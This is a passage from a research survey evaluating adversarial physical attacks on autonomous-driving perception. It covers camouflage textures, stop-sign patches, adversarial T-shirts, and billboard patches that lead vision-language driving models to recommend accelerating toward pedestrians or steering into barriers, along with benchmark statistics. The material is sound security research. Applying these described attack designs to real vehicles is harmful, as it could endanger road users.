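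*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) put the attack into the object itself, but in a form that ordinary paint could not copy. A Gaussian splat is a 3D model made of many soft blobs whose colour can change with the viewing direction. The researchers rendered a car in Cycles from 210 angles, with a normal surface in 110 views, a road texture in 80 views from above and a stop-sign texture in 20 views from behind. They then trained a splat on these images, and the hidden textures appeared only from the matching directions. YOLOv8's confidence fell as the camera moved towards those directions, and in some frames it missed the car. An average over all 210 angles could make this car look mostly safe, even though the attack covers every view from certain directions.

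### One adversarial object or several

Experiments that change only the number of adversarial objects seem to be rare. UPC and CAC score one camouflaged person or vehicle at a time. Hu and colleagues came closer by labelling the camouflaged car separately from the ordinary ones and measuring its effect on its neighbours, but they always used one camouflaged car. *ALLUDE* (2026), a newer system, isolates the effects of the detector, the environment and the camera's path, but not the number of objects.

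Yeghiazaryan and colleagues placed one to five vehicles in each PyTorch3D test scene but report a single score for all scenes. They made the textures using only one vehicle per image, so that a camouflage wouldn't depend on other camouflaged cars nearby. Splitting the test scores by number of vehicles would give a first hint of whether that number matters, but it wouldn't be conclusive because the number of camouflaged cars rises with the total.

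Adding a second camouflaged car doubles the total area of the pattern. The new car may also hide part of the first one, or may have to stand farther away to avoid doing so. If a test counts any missed car as a success, adding cars can also make the attack look stronger even when the detector is no more likely to miss each one. For example, if a detector misses each camouflaged car 20% of the time, independently of the others, the test would report a success rate of 20% with one car and 59% with four.

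A better design keeps the same cars in every image. Suppose four identical cars stand side-on along an arc 20 metres from the camera, with gaps between them. The script changes only which cars carry a patch and how large each patch is, so distances and occlusion stay the same. The table shows the total patch area in square metres.

| Area of each patch | 1 car with a patch | 2 cars | 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
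| 0.5 m² | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 m² | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 m² | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Along a row, each patch keeps its size while the number of patches grows. If the miss rate per patched car stays constant, the patches work independently. Comparing the three combinations with a total of 2 m² shows whether one large patch is more effective than several small ones. All the patches need cells of the same width, or the tester would change the pattern's resolution along with its area.

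The patches also have to rotate among the four cars, because a 90-degree field of view stretches the image towards its edges. The two outer cars fill about a third more pixels than the inner ones at the same distance. Patching one, two or all four cars gives 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 combinations. With three patch sizes and both an adversarial and a random pattern, that makes 66 images. Adding one with ordinary paint on every car brings the total to only 67 images per camera position for each place and lighting condition. Scoring the patched and unpatched cars separately would also show whether a patch affects the cars beside it.

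## 2023–2025: benchmarks that change only the attack

Teams test their camouflage with different cars, streets and camera positions, so their scores don't show which camouflage is stronger. An aligned comparison renders every attack at the same places, angles and distances and in the same weather, so a difference in score comes from the texture. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than forty physical attacks in *PADetBench* and found that most of the papers lacked this kind of comparison.

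Alignment controls only for differences in the scene, so one texture may still outperform another because it covers more of the car or was optimised against a different detector.

### Three attacks in eight scenes

*Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark called the Discrete and Continuous Instant-level (DCI) dataset. (This is a different Zhang from the inventor of CAMOU.) Jiang and colleagues describe the same experiments at greater length.

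The continuous part has seven scenes, such as a car leaving a parking lot or turning left at a junction. Six use a driver's viewpoint and one, at a traffic circle, uses a monitoring camera. Each scene comes in three conditions: clear noon, clear night and a wet, cloudy sunset. The discrete part, which counts as an eighth scene called "overall", samples 40 angles, 15 distances and more than 20,000 positions, with varying light and haze.

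The target is always an Audi E-Tron. As in DAS and FCA, CARLA draws the street and a neural renderer draws the car. DCI also passes the colour, strength and direction of the light to the neural renderer, so the car should get darker when the street does. But the images are still composites, and FCA's texture did no better than a random pattern when CARLA rendered it directly.

The table shows the AP for the overall scene. ASA (Attention on Separable Attention) is a camouflage from 2022.

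| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.4 | 73.4 | 56.8 | – |
| ASA | 41.6 | 65.7 | 44.8 | 14.5 |
| FCA | 56.8 | 68.4 | 47.2 | 7.7 |
| DAS | 57.4 | 65.7 | 50.5 | 7.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ASA is about twice as effective as the other two attacks, though most of its lead comes from YOLOv3. On the other two detectors, ASA lowered AP by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 7.3 for FCA and 7.0 for DAS. AP fell by an average of 6.8 points on YOLOv6, the most robust detector, and 13.4 on YOLOv3.

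DCI has no random-texture control to compare these drops with. Jiang and colleagues trained the textures on the discrete part of DCI and mention no separate test set, so the overall scores may come from scenes the optimiser had already used. The seven continuous scenes are a better test of new surroundings.

### Similar results in different weather

Both papers report that results in the same scene were similar in different weather. The full scores support this only for some scenes. At the traffic circle, YOLOv3's AP on the ordinary car was 77 at noon, 39 at night and 74 at sunset. In one of the two scenes with a stationary observer, the ordinary car's score hardly changed, but the effect of the attacks did:

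| Texture, YOLOv3 | Noon | Night | Wet sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| ASA | 50.9 | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| FCA | 91.7 | 64.1 | 88.5 |
| DAS | 96.5 | 81.7 | 72.5 |

FCA lowered the detector's score by 8 points at noon and 35 at night. DAS lowered it by 3 points at noon and 26 at sunset. A tester who used only the noon images would have concluded that both attacks were nearly harmless here.

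The scenes differed even more than the weather. In the left-turn scene, the adversarial textures made the car easier to detect, raising AP by about 7 points for both YOLO detectors when averaged over the attacks and conditions. (The summary table in Jiang and colleagues prints this result beside a stationary scene, because its rows have slipped by one.)

The researchers also suggest that attacks may be approaching a common limit, since the three camouflages gave similar precision-recall curves in the parking lot. That scene is weak evidence of a limit because the three detectors averaged an AP of only 30 on the ordinary car there, so no attack could lower the score much further. Three attacks are also too few to support a claim about the whole field.

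PAN (Physical Attack Naturalness), another CARLA benchmark from 2023, uses 2,688 images with varied conditions to study how natural attacks look to people instead of how detectors score them. Alignment matters here too, because a camouflage that stands out in bright sun may pass for ordinary paintwork at dusk, so it would be unfair to compare one attack at noon with another at dusk.

### 23 attacks and 48 detectors

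PADetBench is much larger than DCI and does not use composites. Lian and colleagues imported the finished textures into Unreal Engine 4, so CARLA rendered them as part of the scene. Their main test has this grid:

3 objects × 10 kinds of weather × 2 elevations × 8 azimuths × 5 distances × 3 places = 7,200 images per attack

The benchmark lists 23 attacks. The main tests use eight textures on vehicles and 12 on people, and a small extra test covers traffic signs. Vehicles and people each have a benign control and a random-noise control. The team reports 8,256 evaluations, where one evaluation is one detector's score on one set of images. Only 1,152 use the full sets of 7,200 images, while 6,912 use sets of about 100 images that vary one condition at a time.

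The next table gives recall on vehicles for six of the 48 detectors. DETR and DDQ belong to a newer family of detectors based on transformers. 3D²Fool is a texture designed to mislead models that estimate distance, so here it tests whether an attack made for one task also works on another.

| Detector | Ordinary | Random noise | ACTIVE | CAMOU | 3D²Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% | 33.7% | 75.2% |
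| DETR | 74.6% | 32.8% | 23.2% | 23.4% | 36.9% |
| ATSS | 97.3% | 80.8% | 51.8% | 54.9% | 92.4% |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 90.3% | 88.5% | 96.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| DDQ | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 97.4% |

ACTIVE was the strongest attack on most detectors, and 3D²Fool was usually among the weakest. CAMOU, from 2019, came surprisingly close to ACTIVE on several detectors. The attacks differed widely in strength on Faster R-CNN and ATSS, which seems inconsistent with the idea that attacks are converging on a common limit.

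Random noise, used as a control, lowered Faster R-CNN's recall more than five of the eight attacks did. The drop it caused was nearly two thirds as large as ACTIVE's on Faster R-CNN and about four fifths as large on DETR. ACTIVE's optimisation clearly added something on both detectors, but much of their weakness is to unusual paint in general.

The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of attack. EfficientNet, RTMDet, DDQ and the newer YOLO models resisted almost every attack, and Lian and colleagues point out that a detector's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its robustness. Training length doesn't explain the differences in robustness either. According to the configuration files the paper lists, DETR trained for 150 passes through its data and did badly, while DDQ trained for 12 and was among the most robust.

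Attacks on people were weaker, and most reduced a detector's recall by less than 20%. The most effective was AdvTexture, a flat pattern whose design partly accounts for the body's three-dimensional shape. It lowered Faster R-CNN's recall on people from 69.0% to 61.5% but raised YOLOX's from 68.5% to 73.1%.

Lian and colleagues think attacks on vehicles do better because they were optimised for many viewpoints, whereas most patterns for people are flat patches meant for a frontal view. These patches worked even less well when placed only on the front of the body, so the team spread them over the whole surface. The explanation is reasonable, but a person also fills far fewer pixels than a car at the same distance, so the camera records less of the pattern. The benchmark doesn't separate the two causes.

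### Recall or average precision

PADetBench uses recall as its main measure, whereas most earlier studies used AP. Its argument starts from the purpose of the attack, which is to make the detector get an object wrong. The error rate is therefore the share of real objects that the detector misses:

error = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

TP (true positives) is the number of real objects found, and FN (false negatives) is the number missed. False boxes elsewhere in the image don't enter the formula, but they do lower AP. The benchmark then calculates the attack success rate from whichever measure M the tester chooses:

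ASR = 1 − M_attack / M_clean

A small example shows what each choice hides. Suppose a test has ten cars, and with ordinary paint the detector finds all ten with high confidence and makes no mistakes. Recall and AP are both 1. Here are three possible results under attack:

| Result under attack | Recall | AP | ASR from recall | ASR from AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all ten with a confidence of 0.6, plus ten false boxes at 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0% | 67% |
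| Misses five cars, no false boxes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Finds all ten, but five with a confidence of only 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The first row supports the argument for recall. No car has disappeared, yet the attack's success rate measured by AP is 67%. That figure is misleading for an attack meant to hide cars, but it would be useful for assessing a different danger, that a vehicle may brake for a false box.

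In the last row, a driving system that ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.5 would miss five of the ten cars, but recall and AP don't change as long as those boxes still count. Lian and colleagues call the 0.5 in their main measures a confidence threshold. In standard detection software, that number is the minimum IoU, and boxes of any confidence can count. If their software calculated recall this way, a score of 97% doesn't mean that a vehicle would act on 97% of the cars.

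The two measures also give different results on the benchmark's real data. ACTIVE's ASR is 68% on Faster R-CNN, 47% on ATSS and 1% on YOLOv5 when computed from recall, and 82%, 72% and 16% when computed from AP. The paper says that ACTIVE exceeds 70%, but its highest recall-based ASR is 69%, on DETR, and about half the detectors have a recall-based ASR below 30%.

Dividing one total by another also lets newly found cars cancel newly missed ones. Suppose the detector finds eight of ten ordinary cars. Under attack, it misses three of those eight but finds the two it had missed before. The benchmark's formula gives 1 − 7/8, or 12.5%. Wei's formula, which follows only the eight cars found at the start, gives 37.5%. The benchmark's value can also be negative, as it was for AdvTexture on YOLOX, which shows that the detector found more cars under attack than before. A value near zero can mean either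 that little changed or that many cars changed in both directions.

### Changing one condition at a time

The team ran five sets of single-factor tests, varying only the weather, place, distance, azimuth or elevation in each. A sixth set moved the camera over a hemisphere around the object. Each cell below gives recall with ordinary paint, random noise and ACTIVE, in that order.

| Condition varied | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 |
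|---|---|---|
| Weather | 99 / 85 / 56% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Place | 99 / 87 / 74% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Distance | 98 / 89 / 76% | 99 / 99 / 99% |
| Azimuth | 100 / 86 / 77% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Elevation | 85 / 49 / 46% | 100 / 92 / 64% |
| Full test of 7,200 images | 85 / 48 / 27% | 98 / 92 / 90% |

YOLOv8 seemed almost immune to ACTIVE in the full test, but in the elevation test it missed more than a third of the camouflaged cars. YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 also fell to about 74% there, from about 97% in the full test. The full test has 7,200 images but only two camera elevations, which evidently leave out most of the range in which these detectors are vulnerable.

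In the elevation test, ACTIVE lowered Faster R-CNN's recall to 46%, while random noise lowered it to 49%, a difference of three cars in a set of about 100 images. At these camera heights, Faster R-CNN had trouble with any unusual surface, and optimising the pattern made little difference.

Single-factor tests also can't show how conditions combine. A detector might find a camouflaged car at long range in daylight and close up at night, but miss it at long range at night. This may partly explain why Faster R-CNN found only 27% of the ACTIVE cars in the full test, a smaller share than in any of these five smaller tests.

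### Why the scores differ from the original papers

Attacks generally did worse in PADetBench than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark includes newer detectors, which are more robust than those attacked in the original papers, and tests a wider and harder range of conditions.

The results for the newer YOLO models fit the first explanation. To check the second, the team repeated several attacks on YOLOv7 without rain, snow, fog, night or distant camera positions. The attacks became notably more effective, and since the detector stayed the same, the conditions must explain part of the gap. Fog, darkness and distance probably obscure the pattern but leave enough of the car's outline for a good detector to recognise.

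Testing under a wider range of conditions can also make an attack look stronger, as it did for ACTIVE on Faster R-CNN. Its ASR from recall was 68% in the full test, compared with 22% to 46% in the five single-factor tests above. Bad weather and dim light can both hurt the detector as well as the pattern.

Two other causes may contribute. A paper that reports AP will often show a larger drop than a benchmark that reports recall, even for identical detections, as the ATSS figures show. The benchmark also changes some of the attacks. Spreading a chest patch over a whole body, or importing a texture onto a different vehicle, may alter the optimised pattern. Rendering each texture once on its original car, in conditions close to its paper's, would show how much the import weakened it.

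### What 7,200 images from three places can establish

The main test has 2,400 images from each location, so those images are no more independent of one another than Hu's 20 views per location.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent images that would give equally precise results:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number per place, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two images from the same place. ρ is 0 if sharing a place makes no difference and 1 if all images from one place give the same result. PADetBench doesn't report ρ, so the table shows several possible values. The margin of error is for a score near 50%.

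| ρ | Effective number of images | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,200 | ±1 point |
| 0.01 | 288 | ±6 points |
| 0.05 | 60 | ±13 points |
| 0.1 | 30 | ±18 points |

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in the data, makes the effective number of images 96% smaller than the actual number. If ρ were 0.05, the effective number could not exceed 60, however many images the script captured at these three places.

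These margins apply to claims about streets in general. For the three places themselves, the benchmark gives detailed, repeatable results, which may be enough for a tester who wants to know how a detector behaves at one particular junction.

Alignment helps testers judge which of two attacks is stronger. A place that is difficult for the detector is difficult under both attacks, so much of that difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The difference still varies from place to place. Suppose ACTIVE beats another attack by 18, 20 and 22 points at the three places. The mean lead is 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5, so the ranking is fairly safe. If the leads are 5, 20 and 35 points, the mean is the same but the margin grows to about 37, and the other attack could easily be stronger elsewhere.

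Such variation can be large. In DCI's tests of YOLOv3 at noon, ASA's lead over FCA ranged from 3 points in the left-turn scene to 41 in one of the stationary scenes. Testing only the left turn, the traffic circle and the parking lot would have given an average lead of 8 points, while testing only the two stationary scenes and one of the straight-driving scenes would have given 37. Scores probably vary less between PADetBench's places, because DCI's scenes also differ in viewpoint and movement, but finding out how much they vary would require separate scores for each place.

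The 48 detectors overlap in a similar way. At least 31 of them use ResNet-50 to extract features from the image, and the configuration files list COCO as the training set. If a texture disrupts ResNet-50's features, many of these detectors may fail together. So if one attack beats another on 40 of the 48 detectors, those 40 results are not independent.

Testing in more places would improve the test without rendering more images. Lian and colleagues say their pipeline supports over ten environments, from city centres to countryside, and each contains many possible positions for a car. A script could choose 30 places and render a different random tenth of the 2,400 combinations at each one, using the same selection for every texture. The total would still be 7,200 images per attack. With ρ at 0.05, the effective number would rise from 60 to about 556, and the margin of error would fall from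 13 points to about 4.

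## 2023–2026: from detector scores to driving outcomes

A benchmark scores a detector one image at a time, but a vehicle rarely acts on a single image. If its camera records 20 images per second, a car driving at 30 mph moves only 67 centimetres between images, so a detector that misses a stop sign in one image may still detect it in the next.

Other parts of the vehicle can also compensate for the mistake. A tracker links detections across successive images and keeps an object on record for a while after the detector loses it. Radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, may register a car whatever pattern covers it. Planning rules may make the vehicle slow down at a junction on its map, or keep to its route when the camera model's output indicates a turn.

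Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested several tracker settings. (This Wang worked on neither DAS nor FCA.) The tracker in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, drops an object after the detector has missed it in six successive frames. Another, from a research paper, waits for 40. If each miss were independent of the others, these would be the chances that the detector misses the object in every frame of a given stretch:

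| Share of frames missed | 6 frames in a row | 40 frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | practically 0 |
| 70% | 12% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

After dropping a sign, Apollo's tracker resumes tracking it once the detector has found it in four successive frames, so a brief gap early in the approach does little harm. But real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so long gaps are more common than one would expect from the table.

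To find out whether the vehicle stops, a tester has to let it drive, as Boloor and colleagues did in their closed-loop tests. Each step t of such a test has three parts:

image(t) = render(state(t))

command(t) = agent(image(t))

state(t + 1) = physics(state(t), command(t))

When a tester scores the model on saved images instead, the model's commands don't affect the images that follow. If a patch makes the model steer left, the next image still shows the road from the middle of the lane. The score can overstate the danger, because the vehicle might have recovered, or understate it, because a small error might have taken the vehicle to a position where the model does even worse.

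### Stop signs and braking distance

Wang and colleagues asked whether published attacks on stop signs would make a vehicle run the sign. Their "system model" lists what such a test needs besides the detector: the software that tracks objects, plans and steers; the vehicle's physical limits; and the traffic situation, such as the speed limit and the position of the sign.

To prevent a stop, the attack has to hide the sign before the vehicle comes within braking distance of it. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop, so with hard braking of 6 m/s² it needs 15 metres at 30 mph and about 20 metres at 35 mph. If the tracker still holds the sign at that distance, the vehicle can stop in time, even if the attack hides the sign from closer up.

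The researchers printed full-size signs with three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE. They filmed the signs at a roadside from 45 to 4 metres away and ran four detectors on the video to measure the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges. The vehicle then drove in the LGSVL simulator, which supplied the sign's true position. The test removed the sign from individual frames at random, at the miss rate measured on the road, so rendering quality did not affect detection. This method treats misses as independent, so the test probably had fewer long gaps in detection than a real drive.

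The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges, but the vehicle never ran an attacked sign at a speed where it stopped for an ordinary one. Under the SIB attack, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so at 30 mph the tracker registered it in time for the vehicle to stop. Each combination of attack, detector and speed had only ten runs, so even where there were no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%.

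RP₂'s 71% on YOLOv2 is only about five points above the benign control, since YOLOv2's misses on the ordinary sign, averaged the same way, come to 66%. YOLOv2 could not detect the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and those distances make up five of the nine ranges. For YOLOv5, the average is 26% for the ordinary sign and 41% for FTE.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. Earlier attacks practised on signs of all sizes equally, but a vehicle that approaches at a steady speed records many more images of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the vehicle starts D₀ metres away and takes η images per second, the number of images recorded by the time the sign reaches width s is:

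F(s) = (D₀ − fL/s) · η/v

Its derivative, ηfL/(vs²), gives the number of images per pixel of width, so the vehicle records four times as many images per pixel when the sign is 30 pixels wide as when it is 60. The new attacks are trained on sign sizes in these proportions, and only at the distances that matter, from the braking distance out to the farthest point where the detector sometimes finds an ordinary sign.

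The next table shows how often the vehicle ran the sign, with ten runs per cell.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result required an additional term that smooths the pattern. The average violation rate is about 72%. Changing only the mix of sizes gave 20%, and restricting only the range gave 28%. For FTE on YOLOv5, violations went from none to frequent, while the average share of frames missed over all distances rose moderately, from 41% to 62%. At the distances that mattered, the share missed more than doubled, from 27% to 57%.

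The zeros for the original attacks also depend on the settings. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 made the vehicle run the stop sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. An existing adversarial T-shirt, designed to hide its wearer from detectors, led to collisions with the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs, and the redesigned shirt in 82%. The paper's claim that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system therefore holds for stop signs with hard braking, but not in general. The paper gives no results for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of the T-shirt collisions might have happened anyway.

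### Three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

In this research, an agent is a complete driving program, usually a trained model with a controller and some hand-written rules. The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which agents drive set routes in the simulator and lose points for violations. In November 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published tests of three agents from the Leaderboard: NEAT, TCP and Rails. They ran all three, which drive using colour camera images, without changing any code.

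The team used CARLA 0.9.10 and streamed the patches into the simulator while it ran. They tested a straight road and a right turn in Town 2, where all three agents normally drive without violations. To make a patch, they drove the agent through the location five to eight times, recorded its camera images and optimised the patch on those recordings. They then put the patch on the road for a new drive.

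One attack was meant to stop the vehicle, and another to steer it into the opposite lane on the straight road or make it miss the turn.

| Agent | Stop on the straight road | Steer left on the straight road | Miss the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Vehicle stopped | Failed; worked with rules off | Failed; worked with rules off |
| NEAT | Vehicle stopped | Failed | Failed, even with rules off |
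| Rails | Vehicle stopped | Not tested | Not tested |

For TCP, the team also tested three controls: no patch, a patch of random noise, and a patch optimised without allowing for changes in light and colour. The vehicle stopped only for the fully optimised patch, and three repeats gave the same results. This is good evidence that the optimisation mattered for TCP at this location, but tests on a single stretch of road can't show how often the attack would work elsewhere.

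The steering patches did mislead the models. TCP's model outputs points for the vehicle to drive through, and the agent converts them into an aim angle. On the straight road, the patches turned this angle to the left, but the steering command stayed almost normal because TCP also receives its route as a series of GPS points. If the next GPS point is straight ahead and the aim angle is 20 degrees to the left, a rule can make the agent steer towards the GPS point instead. When the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the vehicle still kept to its lane. They calculate that these rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in Town 2.

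The controller can weaken an attack too. Both agents use a PID controller, which calculates the steering command u from the error e, here the angle between the vehicle's heading and its aim:

u = K_p · e + K_i · (sum of recent errors) + K_d · (change in e)

The three K values are fixed weights. A short or slight change in the aim affects the sum only a little, so the controller may smooth it out. The team suspects this is why NEAT still took the turn with its rules off. When they turned off the rules and forced a constant wrong aim, the vehicle left its lane, so the controller doesn't block a strong and lasting error.

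The driving models that crashed in the 2019 steering experiments had no such rules and turned camera images directly into commands. The newer agents' rules did not prevent the stops. This makes sense, because a rule that overrides the brake would be dangerous whenever the obstacle is real. An agent that follows GPS points can therefore be easy to stop on the road even if it is hard to steer off it, and stopping there may cause a rear-end collision.

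### Patches that daylight bleached

In CARLA's daytime settings, sunlight bleached the patches' colours, so the agent's camera recorded different colours from those the team had optimised. The team considered modelling this change but instead switched off lighting for the patch, setting its material to "unlit" so that it emitted its own colours, as a screen does.

Some colour differences remained, so the optimiser also applied a slight blur and random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation of up to about 10%. The resulting patch stopped TCP, while the patch made without these steps did not.

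The result applies less directly to a printed patch, which would get darker in shade and paler in sunlight, because the simulated patch uses an unlit material. The team doesn't report driving results separately by time of day or weather, so the tests don't show how much either affects the agents' responses.

Rules and controllers don't always protect the vehicle. In the closed-loop tests in *AD²* (2026), even intermittent disturbances of the camera images caused severe failures. Those attacks changed the images rather than objects in the scene, but the same feedback matters for adversarial objects, because one wrong command changes every image that follows.

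### Two pedestrians and a flower

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a vehicle in CARLA stop by printing a picture on pedestrians' T-shirts. The picture was a red camellia, optimised to make a detector report a stop sign. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture, or two wore half each and stood so that the halves lined up in the vehicle's camera view. In some runs, the pedestrians walked along the pavement at about the vehicle's speed to stay in view. SimLingo, an agent that describes the scene in words before it drives, controlled the vehicle.

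The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the vehicle came to a full stop while the agent reported a stop sign.

| T-shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain camellia | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Adversarial camellia | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A single standing pedestrian with a plain camellia nearly doubled the agent's stop-sign reports, from 10 to 19 per run, but the vehicle never stopped. The team concludes that the pattern has to stay in view long enough to make the vehicle stop, and the results for the standing and walking pairs fit this.

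The controls don't clearly show that optimising the flower helped. The difference between five stops in ten runs and three in ten could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.65), and even the difference between five and one could be chance (p = 0.14). On YOLOv5, the detector used to make the pattern, the adversarial flower worked in 33% of images and the plain one in 0.7%. A tester with only the detector scores would have concluded that the optimisation was essential, but in the driving test any red flower might have done nearly as well.

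Closed-loop results also need a benign control to separate the effects of an attack from failures that would have happened anyway. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason before they act, found that off-road driving was hard to attribute to the attack because the models already did badly in those scenes without it. An attack can also make a vehicle on an unstable path avoid one accident before it has another, so a tester who counts only collisions may record an improvement.

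### Live tests that leave the loop open

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, built a benchmark in which a detector runs live in a simulator but doesn't control anything. A Tesla Model 3 with an adversarial pattern drives through a CARLA town, a camera follows 20 metres behind, and the detector processes 400 frames as they arrive. The researchers first trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 further on CARLA images, because the standard versions did poorly on them. They made the patterns in different towns from those used for testing.

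This table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5. TPA is another vehicle camouflage.

| Surface | YOLOv5, Town04 | YOLOv3, Town04 | YOLOv5, Town03 | YOLOv3, Town03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Random patch | 24.3 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Adversarial patch | 16.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 73.6 |
| Random camouflage | 98.2 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| DAS | 56.2 | 65.8 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| TPA | 62.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 56.9 |

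In Town04, the random patch had nine tenths of the adversarial patch's effect on YOLOv5, while random camouflage had almost no effect. The optimisation therefore contributed far more to the camouflage's effect than to the patch's. In Town03, both camouflages lowered YOLOv3's AP more than the patch did, although Li and colleagues conclude that patches are more effective than camouflage.

They also report an ASR, which is the fall in the number of detected vehicles divided by the number detected on ordinary images. The ASR is 66% for the random patch on YOLOv3 in Town03, although AP barely fell. Both can be true if the ASR ignores low-confidence boxes and AP includes them.

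In the benchmark's second part, the agents do drive, but the danger comes from hostile traffic, such as a car that cuts in, rather than from adversarial objects. One agent's collision rate in Town02 rose from 34% in normal traffic to 81% in hostile traffic. Because no run combines the two parts, the benchmark can't show whether a pattern that halves a detector's AP would cause collisions.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three vision-language models, which take camera images, describe the scene and recommend an action in words. In CARLA 0.9.14, they put a one-metre-square patch on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. They also put a patch two metres wide and one metre high on a motorway billboard to make the model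 recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

The attack needed only the models' answers. An evolution strategy, similar to the one Hu's team used, tried random variants of the patch and compared each answer with the desired sentence. To do this, a separate text model turned both into lists of numbers, g and t, and the optimiser minimised:

loss = 1 − (g · t) / (‖g‖ ‖t‖)

The loss is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, which usually means that the sentences have similar meanings.

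ASR here is the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action. The last column shows how often the model mentioned the pedestrian without the attack and with it.

| Model | ASR, crossing | ASR, motorway | Unsafe advice without the attack | Pedestrian mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% | 92.3 → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% | 89.7 → 34.8% |
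| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% | 94.6 → 48.2% |

LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and gave the unsafe advice in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. Noticing the pedestrian was evidently not enough to make its advice safe. However, the test counted words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so a description of an empty crossing would also have counted as mentioning the pedestrian.

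Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, but they score the models' advice frame by frame and do not report whether the vehicle collided or left its lane. They also measure how long the bad advice lasted, which is more useful than a simple average. The longest unbroken run of bad advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames at half-second intervals, or more than three seconds. The team concludes that requiring agreement over three to five frames would not stop the attack.

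However, the motorway timing is hard to reconcile with driving at a steady speed. The patch becomes visible from 80 metres away, a distance the vehicle covers in 3.4 seconds at 85 km/h, long enough for about seven frames. But the paper reports 8 to 12 frames per trial, and an average unbroken run of 7.8 frames for LeapVAD. If the vehicle had followed advice to accelerate, there would have been even fewer. The study also has no random-patch control, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from putting an unusual picture on the billboard.

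### How far leaderboard agents resemble deployed vehicles

Leaderboard agents are useful because anyone can download them, inspect their rules and repeat a test. They also share some kinds of components with real driving software, including route following and PID control. The Carnegie Mellon tests therefore show a mechanism that could protect a deployed vehicle, but not how often it would, because a manufacturer's rules, sensors and thresholds may be quite different.

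The agents learn to do well in a competition, which affects what they are good at. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues checked 27 of them and found that only SimLingo reliably stopped for stop signs and drove on when there was none. They suspect that the scoring is to blame. Running a stop sign multiplies an agent's score by 0.8, a loss of only 20%. Attacking stop signs makes little sense if the agent ignores ordinary ones, because an agent that passes an adversarial sign without stopping might have run an ordinary one too.

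A camera-only agent also lacks the cross-checks that lidar, radar or a separate emergency-braking system would provide. These could prevent a collision with a camouflaged car, but they might not help with a false stop sign. The pipeline that Wang and colleagues assembled is closer to a deployed one in some respects. It uses a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people use on real roads. But it still relies on a single camera to find the sign, and the team left commercial systems such as Tesla's to future work. Manufacturers can run these tests on their own software in a simulator, but outside researchers usually can't because the code is private.

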